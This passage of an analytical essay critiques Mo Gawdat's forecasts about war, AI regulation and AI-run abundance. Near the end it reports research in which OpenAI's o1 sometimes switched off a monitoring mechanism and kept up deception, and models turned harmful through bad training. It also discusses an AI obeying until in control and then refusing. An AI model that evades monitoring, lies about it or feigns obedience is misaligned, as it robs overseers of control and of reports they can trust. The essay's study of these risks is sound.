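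Lenders do earn money from rearmament. Germany changed its debt rules in 2025 so that it can borrow for any military spending above 1% of GDP, and it spent 2.3%. But Germany is rearming largely because Russia invaded Ukraine, and the money lenders earn from this doesn't show that they wanted the invasion. In *Appeasing Bankers* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner found that financiers in several countries approaching war tended to oppose it because they feared for economic stability.

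Bartlett's alternative was that leaders fight for status. The historical evidence supports him more than Gawdat. For *Why Nations Fight* (2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow examined the motives behind 94 wars since 1648. Standing made up 58% of the motives and material interest only 7%, though identifying the motives of past leaders involves a lot of judgement. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why even leaders who want neither money nor status might fight. They may misjudge an enemy that has reason to bluff, or attack now because they can't trust a rival that is growing stronger to keep a promise later.

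Gawdat's forecast doesn't depend on his theory about lenders. He agreed with Bartlett that money is a measure of power, and said there would be more war even if superintelligence made money unimportant. He also suggested giving powerful people as many yachts as they like in return for not harming anyone, but this won't work if leaders want status, because a yacht brings little status when everyone can have one.

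### What the military budget could buy

Gawdat told Bartlett that 10 to 12% of the $2.71 trillion the world spent on arms in 2024 would give everyone free health care. His total is right, since SIPRI originally put military spending that year at about $2.72 trillion. But he described it as money for things that explode, and SIPRI also counts salaries, pensions, maintenance and research. Military spending rose to $2.89 trillion in 2025, or $352 per person.

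The share Gawdat wants for health care comes to between $271 billion and $325 billion a year, or $34 to $41 for each of the world's 8 billion people. WHO's *From Surge to Slowdown* (2025) reports that the world spent $10.6 trillion on health in 2023, about $1,300 per person. Gawdat's sum would pay for about 3% of that spending.

It wouldn't even pay for basic care. The World Bank's *Low-Income Countries Spend Just $17 Per Capita Annually on Health* (2025) puts the minimum cost of a basic package of essential services at $60 per person. *Health care spending is not evenly distributed* (Picci, 2026) shows an enormous gap between countries in average spending from all sources.

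| | Dollars per person per year |
|---|---|
| Governments and donors in low-income countries | 17 |
| Gawdat's 10 to 12% | 34 to 41 |
| All health spending in low-income countries | 45 |
| Basic package of essential services | 60 |
| All health spending in high-income countries | 3,038 |

Gawdat may have confused the full cost of health care with the cost of improving it. In a study published by WHO (2017), researchers estimated the cost of reaching 16 health targets in 67 low- and middle-income countries, home to three quarters of the world's people. Their less ambitious scenario required an extra $274 billion a year by 2030, almost exactly 10% of the military spending Gawdat cites. That money would add to those countries' existing health spending and wouldn't make care free for everyone.

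Gawdat could have made a smaller claim that was both true and striking. Raising government and donor spending in low-income countries from $17 to $60 per person would cost about $30 billion a year for some 700 million people, or about 1% of the world's military spending. Gawdat called moving the money "a simple decision", but governments have recently been moving money from aid to the military. SIPRI notes that Britain cut its overseas aid in 2025 to help pay for a larger military.

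### Regulating what people do with AI

Gawdat wants governments to regulate the use of AI rather than its design. He told Bartlett that nobody can design a hammer that drives nails but can't kill a person, though the law can punish someone who kills with one. He also wants limits on surveillance and mandatory labels on all AI-generated content. He liked a Scandinavian plan, evidently Denmark's, to give people copyright over their own face and voice. He asks investors not to fund any AI they wouldn't want their daughters to be on the receiving end of, such as sex robots and autonomous weapons.

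Labels on AI-generated content would help honest people more than they would stop dishonest ones, who can remove them. Labels also do nothing about the concentration of power. China has required them since September 2025, and its government can still watch its citizens as closely as before.

His appeal to investors conflicts with the first dilemma, because if one refuses a profitable deal, another can take it. He also said that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is legally obliged to keep advancing AI for the sake of shareholders. This exaggerates the law, because American courts give executives wide discretion over how to run a company. Alphabet's founders also control about half of the votes. Pichai has strong commercial reasons to continue, but the law leaves him and the founders a choice.

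The hammer comparison works because one person with a hammer can't kill many people before somebody stops them. Gawdat lists manufactured viruses among the weapons of the age of AI. If someone made and released one with an AI's help, prosecuting them afterwards wouldn't undo the deaths. A developer also can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Governments restrict who can possess plutonium and dangerous pathogens because it would be too late to act after someone had misused them. The nuclear treaties that Gawdat praises work the same way.

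Punishing misuse is also a weak remedy for the abuses he fears most, since a government that spies on its people usually controls the police and prosecutors. He also doesn't keep to his own rule. He told Bartlett that the great mistakes with AI were putting it on the open internet, teaching it to write code and letting AI agents instruct other AIs. Those were all decisions about how to build and release AI, and companies made them before anyone had used it to commit a crime.

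## Why he expects rule by AI to bring abundance

Gawdat thinks the leaders he blames for the dystopia will end it without meaning to. To stay ahead of their rivals, they will hand more and more decisions to AI, and he expects AI to decide better than they did. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he told Bartlett he had "enough evidence" to argue that this handover would be our salvation. He presented no data, but he did have an argument, which he explained most fully on Digital Disruption. It has five steps:

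1. Anyone who competes without the best available decision-maker loses.
2. AI will become the best decision-maker, so rival leaders will have to give it all their important decisions. This is the second dilemma.
3. Intelligence brings order to a universe that tends towards disorder, and greater intelligence does so with less waste.
4. War and destruction waste lives, money and energy.
5. AI in charge will therefore end them and provide for everyone.

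Gawdat illustrates the first two steps with law firms. If one firm uses AI, the others must follow or become irrelevant. He expects the same of armies, because once an AI controls one side's missiles, the other side's human generals can't respond without AI. Fortune (2025) quoted his conclusion that world leaders "will have to replace themselves" with AI or lose their advantage.

The next two steps are based on an idea he calls the minimum energy principle. He told Nielson that one day a general will order an AI army to kill a million people, and the AI will ask the general why he is so stupid when it could talk to the enemy's AI in a microsecond and save everyone.

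Even if all this is right, it is a better reason to expect peace than abundance, because an AI that avoids waste might leave people alone without providing for them.

### The life he promises

Gawdat expects the cost of energy and production to fall almost to zero. He told Bartlett that within 10 or 12 years people could build a society in which they forage for an iPhone as hunter-gatherers foraged for berries. "Nanophysics" would make the phone out of thin air, and robots would repair cars for a few cents. The Portobello Bookshop's description of *Alive* calls this a possible "machine-driven utopia".

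Work would be optional, so Bartlett could spend the morning with his dogs, go to the gym and still build businesses if he enjoyed it. Gawdat compares this life to the 1950s and 60s, when he says people went home at five for tea, and to the lives of hunter-gatherers, who he says hunted once a week and gathered for a couple of hours a day. His picture of hunter-gatherers is too rosy. The anthropologist Richard Lee found in the 1960s that the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari spent about 17 hours a week getting food, but worked about 42 hours once he included toolmaking and housework.

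Bartlett doubted that people would stop working, since those with unlimited money tend to go back to work. Evidence from Swedish lottery winners suggests that both men have a point. The winners cut their working hours only modestly, and Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020) that winners of large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later.

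### Leaders want AI that wins

The second dilemma is convincing where speed decides the outcome, as in shooting down missiles, but less so for the decision to start a war. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check that the other is keeping this promise, but both leaders have a selfish reason to keep it, because a leader who hands an arsenal over entirely to an AI no longer commands it. Gawdat says leaders will delegate to hold on to power. That motive gives them a reason to let AI decide how to achieve their goals, but to keep choosing the goals themselves.

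Leaders will also choose which AI to use. An army that tested its AI would notice if the AI refused orders, and would retrain or replace it. Competition therefore favours AI that wins and obeys, whether or not it's kind. Gawdat told Nielson he sometimes worries that capitalists will hear his argument and change their tactics. He said the outcome was inevitable even then, but didn't explain why.

He could answer that a very intelligent AI would obey until it was in control and only then refuse. But an AI with terrible goals could do the same, and nobody watching could tell the two apart.

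*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes much the same handover ending in catastrophe. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Competition pushes each of them to replace people with AI, one sensible-looking step at a time. The losses reinforce each other. For example, a government funded by taxes from AI companies needs its voters less, and those companies can spend their money on shaping laws and public opinion. People could lose their influence for good without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling, because they would have nothing left to bargain with.

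Gawdat thinks that how well institutions treat people depends on the intelligence of whoever is in charge, so he wants humans out of power. Kulveit and colleagues think it depends largely on whether the institutions need people, so they see handing power to AI as the danger. Kuwait, where oil money pays for the state and the emir has suspended parliament, fits their explanation better. Gawdat's has never been properly tested, since nobody has lived under a ruler far more intelligent than any human.

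People might avoid Kulveit's outcome if they had AI that was loyal to them and warned them what they were losing. But that AI would need the right goals in the first place.

### Efficiency needs a goal

Gawdat tries to get those goals from physics. Under the thermodynamic principle of minimum energy, a system whose entropy (roughly, its disorder) and volume stay fixed settles at the lowest internal energy it can reach. Similarly, a ball in a bowl loses energy to friction until it stops at the bottom. The ball has no wish to be there, and we can't infer from its behaviour what an intelligent being will want. Minimum energy would be an alarming goal for running the Earth, because getting rid of people would remove the need for power stations.

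Gawdat's account of disorder has a similar problem. He told Bartlett that a dropped mug doesn't put itself back together, that an untended garden becomes a jungle, and that the role of intelligence is to bring order to such chaos. The mug is a good example of entropy, but the jungle isn't, because it's full of intricate living things that get their energy from sunlight. It looks like chaos only to somebody who wanted a garden, so what counts as order, like what counts as waste, depends on what somebody wants.

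He also pointed out that anyone who can build a business for $200,000 won't choose to spend a million. But wanting to save money doesn't explain why they want a business, and a general with a very efficient AI might just fight a war for less money.

Bartlett asked whether an efficient AI would object to the demands people make on health services. Gawdat said that this was "definitely true", and that it wouldn't let Bartlett fly between London and California either. Bartlett then said that his future children would be an inefficiency too. Gawdat replied that life creates abundance by making more life. In his example, tigers eat the weakest deer and fertilise the trees, which feed the other deer. This answer replaces efficiency with the goal of having as much life as possible, which offers little reassurance to the weakest individuals.

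The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general objection in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding the means to an end, which an agent can have whatever the end is. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could be extremely efficient and still kill everyone, because human bodies contain atoms it could use and leaving those atoms unused would be wasteful.

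The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that a dangerous AI is likely. Some philosophers think there are moral truths and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Gawdat seems to believe something similar. He told Bartlett that if people ordered AI to reduce humanity from 7 billion to one, it would eventually decide that this was the wrong objective, as any smart person would. Bostrom has answered this kind of argument by saying that an AI could be superb at getting results while lacking whatever else moral understanding requires.

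Gawdat contradicts himself here. When he blames people for the dystopia, he says intelligence has no polarity, meaning it is neither good nor bad in itself. That can't be true if superior intelligence is altruistic by definition, as he claims when he predicts the utopia.

### Would a cleverer AI care more?

His case is stronger without the physics. Gawdat told Bartlett that the smartest people who aren't controlled by their egos want all species to continue. He described a curve to Nielson in which people do more good as they become more intelligent, until they are clever enough to lead a country or a company but not clever enough to talk to an enemy. At that point they start doing harm, and with still more intelligence they would do good again. He has no measurements for this curve, and his claim about the smartest people excludes most counterexamples by leaving out those controlled by their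 egos.

The philosopher Peter Singer argued more carefully in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning leads people to care about outsiders, because it's hard to justify treating one's own group as more important. People have widened their concern, but slowly and with large exceptions. For example, they are far more intelligent than chickens but kill more than 70 billion of them a year.

The evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate is firmer. For *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos had groups play the prisoner's dilemma many times. In this game two players do well if both cooperate, but either can gain in a single round by cheating. When future rounds mattered enough, groups with higher intelligence scores learned to cooperate most of the time, while groups with lower scores cooperated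 much less.

Fearon argued that leaders sometimes fight because they misjudge an enemy's bluff. If so, two AIs that could inspect each other's plans might avoid war in the same way, by finding a deal that both preferred. Gawdat's story about the general would then be quite realistic. But cheats in these games have to fear that the other player will stop cooperating. People who had handed over their weapons and no longer worked couldn't make that threat, so the AIs could keep the peace with each other and still neglect people.

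Hinton proposed a way around this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, because the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Such an AI would look after people without needing anything from them. Hinton said he didn't know how to do this technically, and he has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. He thinks researchers will have to build this care into AI, whereas Gawdat expects it to come with intelligence.

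### Can people raise AI well?

In Gawdat's own family comparison, AI is the child, and he calls bringing it up "raising Superman". He told Nielson that Superman became a hero because his adoptive parents taught him to protect and serve, not because of his powers, and that other parents could have raised a supervillain. AI's adoptive parents are the people whose words end up in its training data, so Gawdat wants enough of them to show that the headlines don't represent humanity.

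This is close to Bostrom's thesis, since Superman's powers don't determine his goals. But Gawdat then says even a badly raised AI will become a teenager, decide its parents are stupid and turn out well.

Training shapes how models behave. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on answers that people had written or ranked. People preferred the answers of a small trained model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Bad training can also carry over to unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice, when asked about other subjects. This didn't happen when the users in the training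 examples wanted the insecure code for a computer security class.

Gawdat also told Nielson that the output of machines is becoming the input for other machines, and he expects this to help AIs outgrow bad parents. But learning from other AIs can also pass on faults. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a model prone to harmful answers write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also began to give harmful answers, but only when both had started as the same model.

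Greater ability hasn't reliably made models more honest. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, let models discover that a monitoring mechanism would interfere with their goal. OpenAI's o1, then one of the most capable models, sometimes switched the monitoring off. When o1 had schemed in a test, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions.

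The researchers designed these situations to elicit misbehavior, so the results don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Newer models may behave better, but their developers have also trained them differently, so greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily be the reason. If good conduct simply came with intelligence, o1 should have been among the most honest models tested, but its lying was among the most persistent.

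### One brain

Bartlett worried that China and the United States would give their AIs conflicting goals, and that the country whose AI was told to dominate would win. Gawdat agreed that this would happen at first, while "super intelligent AI" still reported to "stupid leaders". In the long run he expects the rival systems to become "one brain", because AIs don't see themselves as belonging to a nation.

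A model can serve one side without having a nationality, though. DeepSeek's chatbot avoids questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre because its developers have to follow Chinese rules. Two AIs with conflicting instructions might compromise, as governments do, but they wouldn't have to merge.

Bartlett also expected voters to want an AI that made their own country prosperous. Gawdat told him to look up "prosperity", and Bartlett read out a definition that mentioned success, wealth, health and well-being. Gawdat concluded that true prosperity meant everyone on Earth having these, though the definition didn't specify whose prosperity it was.

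A single AI would end the rivalry between countries, but it would have no rival to limit its mistakes. Bartlett said he couldn't refute the idea of one AI governing the world as long as its directive was clear, then remembered that there are always unintended consequences.

### What would still be scarce

Gawdat told Bartlett that if people kept consuming more, the price of everything would fall to zero. Higher demand usually raises prices, so even if the directive turned out well, production would have to become cheaper faster than demand grew, and some things still wouldn't become cheap.

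Land is the clearest example. A tenant with a basic income of $2,000 a month might pay $800 in rent and spend the rest on other things. If robots make the other things free, the tenant has another $1,200 to offer for a home, and so does everyone else who wants to live in the same place. Rents there could rise towards $2,000, and landlords would get most of the benefit. People without jobs could move somewhere cheaper, and robots could build more homes, but the amount of land in central London would stay the same.

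Energy wouldn't be free either. Sunlight and wind cost nothing, but people pay for panels, turbines, cables and batteries. The average American uses energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts, including fuel for cars and heating. For 8 billion people to do the same would take 72 terawatts, more than three times what the world uses now, even without extra luxuries such as yachts. Gawdat seems to accept that there would be limits, since he said that people could have anything they wanted but shouldn't over-consume, and he expects AI to stop Bartlett's flights.

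Status can't become abundant, because one person can rise only if somebody else falls. Gawdat is probably right that people wouldn't care about Ferraris if everyone had one. They would instead compete for things that robots can't copy, such as a house on a particular beach or the attention of somebody they admire. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Even with that competition, cheap food and medicine for everyone would be an enormous improvement.

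### A CERN for AI

Gawdat would rather not wait for leaders to hand power to AI. His other route to utopia is "mutually assured prosperity", in which countries cooperate because they all gain, rather than out of fear as under mutually assured destruction. He cites the CERN physics laboratory and the International Space Station as models. He has asked governments, including those of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, to host the world's AI scientists, who would stop competing and build AI for everyone.

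Neither model has brought the US and China, the two main rivals in AI, together as full partners. A US law has largely kept NASA from working with China since 2011, and China built its own space station. Both countries take part in experiments at CERN, but neither is a member. Physicists can also share their results more easily than AI developers can, because more capable AI could give someone a better army or a monopoly, and a new particle doesn't. Gawdat praises these projects for making everything open source, but a shared AI project that did the same would also give its AI to the criminals he worries about.

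Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a less ambitious plan in 2023. Fortune quotes his view that superintelligence projects would probably need something like the IAEA, the agency that inspects nuclear sites. Countries and companies could then keep building their own AI within limits. They would have to give up much less than under Gawdat's plan, but they would still be racing each other.

Gawdat told Nielson that he hoped for a treaty partway through the dystopia, and that it would be sad if fear of destruction brought it about. By June 2026 he thought only a disaster would lead to one. The Cuban missile crisis partly supports this view, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests less than a year later. But the same three countries signed a treaty in 1967 against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, before anyone had stationed one there.

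A disaster might not be enough, either. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. An AI disaster could similarly speed up the race if each side decided it needed better AI to protect itself from the next disaster.
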